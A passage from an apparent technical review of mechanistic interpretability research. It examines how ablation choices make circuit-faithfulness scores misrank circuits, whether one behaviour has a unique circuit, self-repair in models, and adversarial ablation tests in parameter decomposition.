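Suppose circuit B agrees with the model on 95% of prompts and circuit W on 80%. If a faithfulness score ranks W above B, a researcher who trusts the score keeps W and loses 15 percentage points of agreement.

### Results for the three replacements

The table shows the share of pairs that the score misranked on the language-model tasks.

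| Task | Pair | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | two variants | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| IOI | reference and variant | 4.4% | 33.9% | 3.9% |
| Greater-Than | two variants | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Greater-Than | reference and variant | 1.7% | 1.7% | 55.6% |
| Docstring | two variants | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Docstring | reference and variant | 8.7% | 14.0% | 29.3% |
| Acronym | two variants | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
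| Acronym | reference and variant | 5.8% | 15.8% | 5.8% |

Faithfulness scores under zero ablation are useless for choosing between Greater-Than circuits, because they do no better than a coin toss, which would misrank about half the pairs. The mistakes are also large. When the scores misranked two variants, the higher-scoring one agreed with the correct range of years 25.5 points less often on average. Variants missing half of the published circuit still scored higher than the reference in 26 of 30 comparisons.

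Zero ablation isn't always the least reliable way to rank circuits. On IOI, mean ablation misranked the published circuit against a variant about nine times as often. Nearly all of its errors involved moderately edited variants. It misranked 2 of 30 pairs when one edge was swapped and 25 of 30 when 5% were. When half were swapped, the variants agreed with the model only 53% of the time, which was bad enough for the score to rank every pair correctly.

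The comparison between zeros and averages on IOI also depends on the formula for the score. The table shows how many of 180 pairs were misranked, where each pair consists of the reference and a variant.

| Score on IOI | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 61 | 7 |
| Logit difference | 9 | 142 |

One possible reason is that this study always counts a larger logit difference as better, even if it exceeds the model's own. A variant that lost components working against the right answer could have a larger logit difference than the model and still score higher than the reference. Geng and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that changing the formula alone does not solve the problem. KL divergence, logit difference and a similar score based on probabilities all favoured the worse circuit in about 4% of comparisons between variants on the four tasks.

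In the InterpBench models, resampling misranked between 0.7% and 16.3% of pairs of variants, while zero ablation misranked up to 70.2%. In one of these models, zero ablation ranked a variant above the known circuit in 71.7% of comparisons, although those variants agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often on average than the known circuit did.

### What the held-out measure can decide

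The comparison between replacements favours resampling because Q itself uses resampled activations. If Geng and colleagues had measured agreement under zeros, scores under zeros would probably have done better. They could not have chosen a neutral measure, because a circuit can't run until something replaces the rest of the network.

The 53.4% for Greater-Than therefore means a circuit's score under zeros doesn't predict its behaviour under resampling. Miller and colleagues would expect the two to differ, because they think a circuit's task depends on the ablation. Yu and colleagues want circuits that work alone, so they could reply that they care about behaviour under zeros. That reply is weaker for InterpBench if the goal is to learn how the model computes, because the correct circuit is known and zero ablation often ranks it below a damaged copy.

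Misranking under resampling avoids this objection, because both numbers then come from the same kind of run. What differs, apart from the prompts, is the standard of success. KL divergence compares all the probabilities, while Q looks only at the answer. Suppose the model slightly prefers "Mary", and two circuits give these probabilities:

| | "Mary" | "John" | KL divergence from model | Same answer as model |
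|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.55 | 0.45 | | |
| Circuit 1 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.007 | no |
| Circuit 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.69 | yes |

On this prompt, the study would count the KL score as wrong for favouring circuit 1, even though circuit 1 is much closer to the model. The model is nearly undecided between the names, while circuit 2 is almost certain. Geng and colleagues accept that the two measures can disagree when the model is nearly undecided, and ask whether the disagreement matters in practice. Under resampling, it usually made little difference. The median loss among misranked pairs of variants on the language-model tasks was 1 point, though the loss was at least 5 points for 333 of the 2,879 pairs.

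A circuit's agreement with the model is also only one sign that the two share a mechanism. Geng and colleagues say they have shown that faithfulness scores fail to rank circuits by behaviour, but not that the scores fail to rank them by mechanism.

### Choosing among the outputs of a search

A researcher who runs a search more than once often has to choose between circuits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much the output of EAP-IG, a popular algorithm, varies. EAP-IG refines EAP by averaging the gradient over several steps between the corrupt prompt and the clean one, because the gradient at a single point can be misleading.

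They ran it on IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, and changed the prompts between runs. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them.

| Change to the prompts | Average overlap | Answers that differ from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawn from the same set, with repeats | 0.561 | 44% |
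| New set from the same source | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased | 0.799 | 15% |

The redrawn sets probably did worst partly because drawing with repeats leaves out about 37% of the original prompts on average. The figures for paraphrases exclude subject-verb agreement, so the rows don't cover the same tasks. Méloux and colleagues tested each circuit on the prompts they had used to find it, so the error rates would probably be higher on new prompts.

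Some of the instability comes from how EAP-IG's edge scores were turned into a circuit. The procedure started with the 30 highest-scoring edges and added more only until some path connected the input to the output. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, this gave IOI circuits of 3 to 12 edges, which disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. A 3-edge circuit and a 12-edge circuit can't overlap by more than 0.25, even if the larger contains the smaller.

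Their results for Greater-Than in the same model bear more directly on the choice between circuits. Six of the seven algorithm settings they tried gave circuits with an error of 19% or 20%. One of these six was the most typical circuit, and its overlap with the other five ranged from 0.086 to 0.571. The error alone gives almost no reason to prefer any of the six, although they contain largely different edges.

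Larger circuits look more stable, partly because larger selections of nodes overlap more by chance. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe CircuitKIT, a software library from Lexsi Labs, in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They ran EAP-IG on three samples of prompts in each of six models, keeping 70% of the nodes each time. The resulting circuits overlapped by 0.80 to 0.92 on average, but two random selections of that size would overlap by about 0.54.

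Geng and colleagues also compared circuits from real searches. They ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which learns a mask over edges, 30 times each on every task, and made every circuit the same size as the reference. On IOI, each algorithm found a different circuit on every run. The table shows how often the KL score misranked two circuits from the same algorithm on the language-model tasks.

| Algorithm | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
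|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

The rates under resampling are higher than for the edited circuits, but most of the mistakes are small, with a median loss of 0.67 points. Each circuit ran on 100 prompts with three sets of resampled activations. On a task with one answer per prompt, that gives 300 answers, so 0.67 points is two answers. For a circuit that agrees with the model 98% of the time, chance variation in Q is around 1 point, though testing both circuits on the same prompts cancels some of it. Many of these pairs are effectively ties, and new prompts could easily reverse their order. The loss was 5 points or more in only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs, compared with 506 of 2,192 under zero ablation.

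Statistical tests can help separate real differences from such noise. Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. Passing such a test makes it less likely that a circuit's result is due to chance, but two different circuits could both pass. A test that uses outputs from an ablated network also can't correct for misleading replacement values. More simply, Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on redrawn prompts and reporting how much the circuit and its error vary.

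### Restoring signals from the intact model

Geng and colleagues blame context distortion for the misrankings. They suggest that W may get the better score because it tolerates the replacement values better than B. To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs from the search results. In every pair, W's agreement was at least 0.5 points lower than B's, and the score wrongly favored W on both sets of prompts. Fifty pairs came from resampling, 25 from averages and 25 from zeros.

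For each pair they did the following:

1. Run the intact model on each prompt and record its activations.
2. Group the connections outside the circuits by the component they lead into, and pick some of the groups at random.
3. Run both circuits again, with the recorded activations on the chosen connections and the original replacements on the rest.
4. Check whether B now gets the better score.

They began with 80% of the groups and worked down to 5%, with ten attempts at each of five levels. After a success, they drew the next, smaller selection from the successful one. They counted a pair as repaired only if the same selection also reversed the ranking on the held-out prompts.

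This repaired 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 from resampling. In 60 cases, a selection at the 5% level was enough, and it typically restored only 17 connections, all leading into one component. A resampled activation can therefore be normal for the component that produced it and still distort the comparison between two circuits that receive it.

However, the test gave each pair up to 50 chances to change an outcome with only two main possibilities. If every connection were restored, both circuits would reproduce the model exactly and tie. Restoring most connections could leave so little difference between the circuits that their ranking is easy to reverse. The repairs carried over to new prompts, so they weren't just accidents of the prompts used in the search. But Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls. A useful control would apply the same procedure to correctly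 ranked pairs. If it reversed nearly all of those too, the 96% would mostly show that rankings of similar circuits are fragile.

In the resampling cases, Q also uses resampled activations, so distortion affects both measures. It can explain their disagreement only if it affects KL divergence and agreement differently. Geng and colleagues don't propose restoration as a new score, because the restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not have computed.

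### Predicting what happens after deletion

A faithfulness score would be more convincing if it predicted the effect of a real change to the model. Seth and colleagues tested this with structural pruning, which permanently removes parts of a model to make it smaller. They ranked the components of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by their importance to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and removed the bottom 30%. The model kept 98.6% of its original accuracy when they ranked components with the best circuit method, compared with 86.6% for EAP, 57.1% for EAP-IG and 51.9% when they removed components at random.

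They compared these results with each circuit's patching score, a normalised faithfulness score measured by patching everything outside the circuit towards its corrupt activations. Across ten ranking methods, this score and the accuracy kept had a Spearman correlation of −0.78, on a scale where −1 means opposite orderings and 1 means identical ones. The rankings with better patching scores tended to produce worse pruned models.

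This figure comes from one model, one task and one random seed, and Seth and colleagues warn against treating it as a general estimate. In their wider experiments, the correlation changed sign between tasks. A negative result also has a plausible explanation. Patching with matched prompts can hide the importance of a component that carries information both prompts share, such as the signal that a yes-or-no answer comes next, but deleting the component removes that information. The worst pruned models got only about 38% of the yes-or-no questions right, which suggests that they had lost more than the reasoning specific to BoolQ.

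Seth and colleagues' experiment with quantization, which stores weights and activations with fewer digits, fits this explanation. They kept the important components at full precision and quantized the rest. The patching score did not significantly predict how much accuracy the model kept (a correlation of 0.23), but the score under zero ablation did (0.73). They suggest that zero ablation more closely resembles the damage from quantization. The experiment compared only nine ranking methods, so it is weak evidence that a score best predicts the effects of changes that resemble its own ablation.

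They also found a circuit for refusing harmful requests, in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that scored well under patching but badly under zero ablation. Under patching, it recovered 85% of the difference between the model's responses to harmful and harmless requests. Setting everything outside the circuit to zero gave a score of −2.61, because the ablated model was less inclined to refuse harmful requests than the full model is to refuse harmless ones. An engineer who had seen only the patching score might wrongly expect the circuit to produce refusals by itself.

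### Benchmarks and known circuits

Benchmarks influence which search algorithms researchers use, so a fault in a benchmark's score can spread. MIB provides standard tests of how well methods locate circuits and the variables a model computes. Seth and colleagues cite MIB for their patching score. If a benchmark ranks algorithms by such a score, an algorithm can do well by finding circuits that tolerate corrupt activations.

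An alternative is to compare each circuit with a known one. Seth and colleagues did this for IOI in GPT-2 small by counting how many of 15 published heads were among each algorithm's 15 most important components.

| Algorithm | Patching score | Zero-ablation score | Published heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 60% |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 60% |
| EAP-GP, another variant of EAP | 1.000 | 0.217 | 67% |
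| IBCircuit, a learned mask | 0.490 | 0.709 | 33% |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 13% |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0% |

Contextual decomposition scored best under zero ablation but found none of the published heads, while EAP-GP found the most heads and scored poorly under zero ablation. However, the published circuit is an imperfect standard because it contains only heads, and 12 of the 15 components that contextual decomposition found were MLPs. ACDC's low scores are also partly due to the set-up, which forced its varying number of edges into a fixed number of nodes.

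InterpBench has a better answer key because its builders specified each circuit, but Geng and colleagues found that the listed edges alone could leave out part of the computation. An InterpBench circuit is a set of nodes, and each node passes its output to every later node that can receive it. When Geng and colleagues kept all these connections, one circuit grew from 30 edges to 587.

Their results also show why measuring a circuit's agreement with the model can't replace comparing it with a known mechanism. In nine of the ten InterpBench models, EAP-IG's circuits agreed with the model more often on average than the known circuit of the same size did, and in the tenth both agreed on every answer. Researchers who chose by agreement, without knowing the true circuits, would usually have preferred one of EAP-IG's. Some of those circuits may contain the essential part of the known one, since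 a known circuit with hundreds of edges could include many that hardly matter. Others may compute the same answers differently.

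## Whether a behaviour has one circuit to find

In most InterpBench models, EAP-IG found circuits that matched the model better than the known circuit did. If ordinary language models are similar, a good circuit isn't necessarily the single mechanism behind a behaviour, since another search could find a different circuit that does equally well. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Xi Chen and colleagues argue that such alternatives are normal. They reject the assumption, which they call the functional anisotropy hypothesis, that each of a model's abilities depends on a unique or nearly unique set of parts.

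### Two IOI circuits with few edges in common

Chen and colleagues started from DiscoGP, which sets deleted edges to zero and looks for a small, accurate circuit that the rest of the network can't replace. They added a penalty for reusing edges. Once a search has found a circuit R, the next one minimises

L = L_accuracy + λ₁ · L_size + λ₂ · L_complement + λ₃ · (1/N) · Σ p(e),

where the sum runs over the edges e in R, p(e) is roughly the probability that the new circuit keeps edge e, and N is the number of edges in the network. The search therefore reuses an edge only if it is hard to replace.

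In GPT-2 small, this produced two circuits for IOI.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the rest of the model | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges found in either. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, though two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. On several grammar tasks and the docstring task, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

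A and B differ much less in their nodes than in their edges. Each uses around 70% of the network's nodes, and the overlap between their nodes is 64.2%, so they largely connect the same heads and MLPs in different ways.

Without the penalty, two searches with different random starting points gave IOI circuits that overlapped by 18.5%, about ten times the overlap expected by chance. Chen and colleagues warn that this can look like consistency when only a few searches are compared. But it also means that the search tends to select certain edges when no penalty is applied. Adding the penalty shows that other edges can also produce the behaviour, but not whether the model uses them as much.

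### The edges that all twenty circuits share

Chen and colleagues then ran 20 searches for each task. With the penalty, the IOI circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 different edges, but only 11 appeared in all of them. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the searches don't converge on a common core.

Yet these circuits do seem to have a common core. Even five random circuits of this size would almost certainly share no edges, and the 11 shared edges are enough by themselves to answer over 90% of IOI prompts correctly.

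Within those 11 edges, Chen and colleagues found a circuit of only three, which form a single path:

input → first MLP → values of head 10.7 → output

It is 86.7% accurate on its own. Wang and colleagues classed head 10.7 as one of two Negative Name Movers, which normally lower the logit of the right name.

Chen and colleagues don't explain how this head can produce the right answer, but one explanation is plausible. The circuit keeps none of the head's query or key inputs, so the head must attend equally to every token, as in Drori's pronoun circuit. Suppose it lowers a name's logit each time it attends to that name. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it would then lower "John" twice and "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" ahead. In the intact model, the head attends mostly to "Mary" and makes the right answer less likely, so if this explanation is correct, pruning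 has reversed the head's role.

Chen and colleagues tested whether any of the three edges is indispensable by cutting them in the otherwise intact model. Accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher when they cut any one edge, but fell to about 31% when they cut any two. This is puzzling, because one cut already breaks the path. The second cut must lower accuracy in some other way, such as through the head's effect on later layers.

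The three edges together were much harder to replace. Deleting them from the IOI circuits lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, and new searches that excluded all three never exceeded 80%. Chen and colleagues then split IOI into two tasks, one with prompts of the form "Mary and John … John gave a drink to" and the other with "John and Mary … John gave a drink to". They found accurate circuits for each task without the three edges, and concluded that even these edges are not essential.

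But splitting the prompts makes the task easier, because the answer is always the first name in one set and always the second in the other. A circuit could therefore succeed by copying the name in a fixed position, without detecting which name is repeated. Testing each circuit on the other set of prompts would show whether it does this.

### Results with other search methods

Chen and colleagues also repeated searches with ACDC and Edge Pruning. For ACDC, they changed only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. For Edge Pruning, they changed the random seed and tried two objectives. The table gives the results for IOI.

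| Search | Replacement | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | corrupted activations | 174 | 608 | 90.8% |
| ACDC | zeros | 302 | 6,951 | 87.5% |
| Edge Pruning, matching the model's probabilities | corrupted activations | 226 | 787 | 97.0% |
| Edge Pruning, preferring the right answer | corrupted activations | 35 | 644 | 98.7% |

Different circuits can do IOI even without zero ablation. But ACDC's circuits shared 29% of their edges when ablation used corrupted activations and only 4% when it used zeros. Edge Pruning's circuits shared 29% when they had to match all of the model's output probabilities and 5% when they only had to get the answer right.

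Chen and colleagues think that matching all the probabilities forces a circuit to keep edges unrelated to IOI, which makes the circuits look more alike. The circuits may also look more alike because the stricter objective rules out those that work differently from the model. Both explanations could be true, and the results don't show how much each contributes.

Changing only the names in the prompts changed which edges EAP selected, but this evidence is weaker because EAP's circuits were relatively bad at IOI. In Pythia-160M, a different language model, 20 searches with the overlap penalty again found IOI circuits that shared very few edges, though their average accuracy was only about 80%.

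### Many mechanisms or many possible prunings

Chen and colleagues believe that a model contains many overlapping mechanisms for the same task, all active when it runs normally. On this view, each search finds one of them. Alternatively, a trained network may have so many useful parts that an optimiser can assemble a working circuit from almost any region, as Drori's nonsense task suggests. Searches could then find many circuits even if the model used only one mechanism.

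The results for A and B are hard to explain if the two are independent mechanisms. After A is removed, the rest of the model still contains 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges, along with about 30,000 others, but it gets only 46.2% of prompts right, no better than guessing between the two names. If B worked independently of A in the intact model, it should still work without A. Perhaps B depends on the 96 edges it shares with A, and the 4.1% overlap matters much more than its size suggests. Or B may work only when nearly everything else is set to zero.

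DiscoGP also selects for low accuracy in the rest of the model, so this figure is weak evidence that the model relies on either circuit.

Three controls would help to decide between these views:

- run the same search on a network with random or shuffled weights
- run it on the trained model with shuffled answers
- use the overlap penalty with corrupted activations in place of zeros

Chen and colleagues report none of these. The "Random Init" method in their tables refers to the starting values of the mask, not the model's weights. They used corrupted activations with ACDC and Edge Pruning, but without the penalty, which they say is incompatible with how Edge Pruning controls circuit size. The first control seems especially important because Conmy and colleagues had some success finding circuits in shuffled networks using zero ablation. Without such controls, the results show that many small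 circuits can do IOI, but not how many mechanisms GPT-2 small uses to do it.

### The counting argument

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that circuits with little overlap should be common. In outline:

1. Treat each edge as adding a fixed amount to the logits on each prompt, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' effects.
2. Divide the possible logits for the whole set of prompts into a grid of small cells.
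3. If there are more circuits of a given size than cells, at least two circuits must fall in the same cell and so have nearly the same logits.
4. If a cell contains enough circuits, some pair in it must have few edges in common.
5. If the model prefers its answers by a wide enough margin, small differences in the logits don't change them.

The proof leaves out layer normalisation and assumes that the effects of edges add up linearly. It also assumes that each circuit's logits are close to the full model's. The proof relies heavily on this last assumption, because without it two circuits in the same cell would agree with each other but could both be far from the model.

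The counting step also works only if there are more circuits than cells, which limits the number of prompts. The proof counts one edge for each head and MLP, which gives 156 edges in GPT-2 small and at most 2^156 circuits. Each prompt at least doubles the number of cells, so with 156 prompts there are at least as many cells as circuits. The proof then no longer guarantees a match, though matches may still exist. Dividing the network more finely would allow more circuits, but a realistic grid would also have far more than two cells per prompt.

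Even where the argument applies, it doesn't support one view over the other. Two sets of edges can add up to the same logits without the model using both as separate mechanisms.

### Every circuit in a tiny network

GPT-2 small has too many circuits to list, but in a tiny network every circuit can be tested. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network, with everything else removed, and found 85 that always gave the right output. On average, there were 535.8 consistent ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, or about 45,500 explanations altogether.

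Part of this variety may come from giving each gate only two values. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when neither input is on, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are. If we count 1 and 2 as "on", the neuron is an OR gate, and if we count only 2, it is an AND gate. Both labels fit what the neuron does, but a description with three values would make it unnecessary to choose between them.

Méloux and colleagues also started with algorithms and looked for them in the network. For example, XOR can be computed as "at least one input is on, but not both" or as "only the first is on, or only the second is". They matched each step of an algorithm to a group of neurons, replaced those neurons' values with values from another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Two different algorithms passed this test perfectly, and together they could be matched to the network's neurons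 in 159 ways. This is stronger evidence of ambiguity than the 85 circuits, because each explanation correctly predicted the effects of interventions as well as the ordinary outputs.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation in the search that started with circuits, and fewer than 2% did in the search that started with algorithms. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

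However, training a small network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. Language models are much larger than these networks but also do many more things with the same parts, so it is unclear whether they would have more explanations or fewer. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models might not have this problem, but argue that anyone who thinks they don't should show why.

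### Different edges for the same computation

Two circuits with different edges can also carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Alireza Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random tokens, a target token, ten more random tokens and then the first five again. The model had to predict the target token next.

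They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, ranging from rarer to more common words, and from a mixture of all four. For each of these five conditions, they ran ACDC three times per model with corrupted activations, which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits varied a lot, but the variation had little to do with word frequency. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 between circuits for the same band and 0.366 between circuits for different bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues also took the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found for only one band. The resulting gain in accuracy on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on that band.

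In the four larger models, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. The edges common to all five included almost all of the known copying mechanism, which consists of previous-token heads and induction heads. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC picks from a family of interchangeable circuits that carry out the same computation.

They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to produce a memorised answer when given another. Ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the tests correctly distinguished them.

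One computation with many interchangeable edges would also explain why Chen and colleagues' 20 IOI circuits share 11 edges that perform most of the task. This explanation may not apply to every task, since copying has an unusually simple mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues also did not penalise overlap between circuits, so their searches could keep returning the same core edges.

### Backup heads and the hydra effect

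Redundancy also complicates tests that remove a component from an otherwise intact model. In GPT-2 small, the Backup Name Movers compensate for most of the damage from removing the Name Movers. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family.

They gave the model factual prompts, such as one about which sport a named athlete plays, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer's output is replaced with its value on another prompt and the later layers are recomputed. They used 15 replacement prompts because a single one gave noisy results.

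Ablating a layer should do at least as much damage as removing its direct effect, because later layers also lose information they might need. For most layers and prompts, it did less. In one example, ablating an attention layer made another attention layer two layers later contribute more to the answer. Some later MLPs normally lowered the answer's logit, and after the ablation they lowered it by less. Made-up numbers show how these changes can hide a layer's contribution:

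| | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Ablated layer | +3 | 0 |
| Later attention layer | +1 | +2.5 |
| Later MLP | −2 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 1.5 |

The ablated layer contributed 3 to the logit, but removing it lowered the total by only 0.5. A test that measures importance by how much ablation lowers the logit would greatly understate the layer's role in the intact model. Researchers can catch some of these cases by also measuring the direct effect, or by ablating the suspected backups at the same time. But a component with a small direct effect can still be important if it works mainly through later layers.

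McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected, can't be the only cause.

Chen and colleagues believe all their circuits are active in the intact model, whereas backup heads are mostly inactive until another component fails. They therefore argue that self-repair doesn't explain their results. But pruning removes about 96% of the network's edges, which could activate backups, so a pruned circuit might include components that contribute only because the usual ones are gone. Measuring each circuit's contribution during a normal run, as McGrath and colleagues did for layers, would help to settle this.

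### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts what the model will do or helps people control it. They point out that Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search partly on these grounds. Physics also has theories that describe the world differently but make the same predictions, such as the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics. Chen and colleagues similarly think circuits remain meaningful as long as researchers don't present one as the only mechanism.

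The comparison with physics works only if the competing explanations agree on whatever their users want to predict. Drori's IOI circuits did not agree on same-gender prompts, so a researcher who wanted to predict the model's answers to those prompts would have needed to know which rule the model used.

A circuit's uniqueness matters less to an engineer who wants to disable a behaviour than to someone who wants to know why the model gives an answer, because two circuits can produce the same answer in different ways. The engineer only needs the circuit's removal to stop the behaviour without damaging anything else, and can test that directly on the whole model.

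If uniqueness does matter, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out or to pass several different kinds of test. They found that choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Predictions about the intact model can rule out more explanations. For example, any rival to Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit would also have to explain the model's mistakes on long lists and stray brackets.

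## Tests that ablate random or worst-case subsets, and tests with proofs

Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit was simple enough for them to work out which inputs should confuse the model, but most circuits aren't that simple. The commenter on Drori's post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* who warned about cancelling deletions proposed a test that doesn't depend on such insight, based on their own work on parameter decomposition.

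### An adversary that chooses the deletions

The usual test ablates everything outside the circuit at once. In the commenter's version, a second optimiser, called the adversary, chooses which outside nodes to ablate and which to leave running, so as to make the loss as high as possible. Give each outside node i a number mᵢ, which is 1 if the node runs normally and 0 if it is ablated. The nodes in the circuit always run. The circuit's score on a batch of N prompts is then

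worst-case loss = max over m of (1/N) · Σ L(xⱼ; m),

where the sum runs over the prompts xⱼ. With n outside nodes there are 2ⁿ choices, too many to try, so the adversary lets each mᵢ take values between 0 and 1 and raises the loss by gradient ascent. A pruning algorithm can use the worst-case loss in place of the ordinary one when it decides which nodes to keep.

In the earlier example of cancelling deletions, the proposed circuit was component A. A outputs 3 on one input and −3 on the other, B cancels A, and C always adds 1.

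| Adversary's choice | Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate B and C | 3 | −3 |
| Ablate B only | 4 | −2 |
| Ablate C only | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate nothing | 1 | 1 |

The usual test covers only the first row, where A distinguishes the inputs perfectly. The adversary can ablate C and leave B running, which gives 0 on both inputs, so the circuit fails. It still fails if ablation replaces B with its average instead of zero, because the adversary can still leave B running.

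The adversary can choose to ablate nothing, so a circuit's worst-case loss can't be lower than the intact model's loss. This rules out Drori's nonsense circuit, because his model doesn't continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is". The commenter adds that researchers no longer need to hold the scale of layer normalisation fixed. Rescaling helped a small circuit only because the rest of the model was ablated, and the adversary can restore the rest.

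The test can also reject a circuit that looks right. In the extended example, a component D outputs 2 and −2 and determines the sign of the full model's answer. A circuit containing only D still fails, because the adversary can ablate A and C but leave B running, which changes the model's output to −1 and 1. To pass, the circuit must also include A, although A and B together contribute nothing in the intact model. Circuits that pass will therefore tend to be larger, and some of their parts may be included only because ablating one part without another would change the output.

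### What random choices can miss

A test that needs less compute ablates random subsets of the outside nodes and averages the loss. It catches the problem in the table, since B is running in half of the possible choices. If a share f of the choices break the circuit, the probability that S random draws all miss them is (1 − f)^S. For B, f is 1/2, so ten draws all miss the problem with probability 1/1,024. But if the circuit fails only for one particular combination of 20 nodes, f is about one in a million, and even a thousand draws would almost certainly miss it.

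A low average loss limits how common bad choices can be. If the loss is never negative and averages 0.1, it can exceed 1 for at most 10% of the choices. A low worst-case loss would cover rare choices too, but an adversary that uses gradient ascent may not find the worst one. Researchers can inspect any choice that breaks the circuit, but if the adversary finds none, a longer or better search still might.

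### The origin in parameter decomposition

The components in parameter decomposition are parts of the weights, not nodes, and they must sum to the original weights. In an appendix, Braun and colleagues explain why it isn't enough to check that the few components needed for an input still work when all the others are removed.

Braun and colleagues count a component as inactive only if the output stays the same when they remove the inactive components partly or completely, in any combination. A weaker test could accept a split that has nothing to do with how the network works. Suppose a network consists of a single weight, 5, and someone splits it into three components: 5 for input 1, 5 for input 2, and a leftover of −5. These add up to the original weight, and each input needs only its own component, but with enough components such a split would amount to a lookup table. It fails the stricter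 test because leaving the second component on for input 1, without the leftover, makes the weight 10. Braun and colleagues couldn't check every combination, so they estimated each component's importance from gradients.

A reader commenting on *Attribution-based parameter decomposition*, Apollo Research's post announcing this work, worried that learned masks might find mechanisms the model doesn't have, as they can in circuit research. One of the researchers replied that the stricter definition should prevent this, because the mask can't do any of the computation itself if every partial removal has to give the same output.

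Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the requirement part of training. They split each weight matrix into simple pieces, each the product of one column and one row of numbers. For each input, a small network predicts every piece's importance g, a number between 0 and 1. The training procedure then multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1. A piece with g = 1 therefore stays unchanged, and lower values of g allow more weakening, down to complete removal at g = 0. The objective penalises high values of g and any change in the output, so a piece should count as important only if weakening it changes the output.

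They tested this on small networks whose mechanisms they mostly knew. In one, which compresses 40 input features into 10 dimensions, the pieces pointed in the same directions as the true mechanisms, with a cosine similarity of 1.000. The method also worked on two networks where the earlier version had failed. In another network, it identified one weight matrix as a single unit, which the earlier version had split into about 100 mechanisms. The researchers think the new answer is right, but they weren't sure beforehand what it should be, so this case is weaker evidence than the others.

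### Six pieces or 150

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added an adversary to the random choices and moved to a real but small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Training left about 10,000 pieces in use, and the model needs 205 of them on average at each token position.

They then looked for the pieces behind single predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They pruned the pieces twice, once with an ordinary mask and once with random and adversarial choices, and tested both results in the same three ways. The table gives the probability of "her".

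| What happens to the other pieces | Ordinary pruning, 6 pieces | Adversarial pruning, 150 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| The mask ablates them | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random strengths | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversary chooses | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six-piece circuit is easy to interpret. One path carries the information that a princess is female to the next position, and another detects the verb "lost" and signals that a pronoun may follow. The same pieces also work for "The lady lost". The circuit does well under ordinary and random ablation, but an adversary limited to four steps of optimisation removes almost all of the probability. Pruning with random choices alone gave a 14-piece circuit that failed just as badly.

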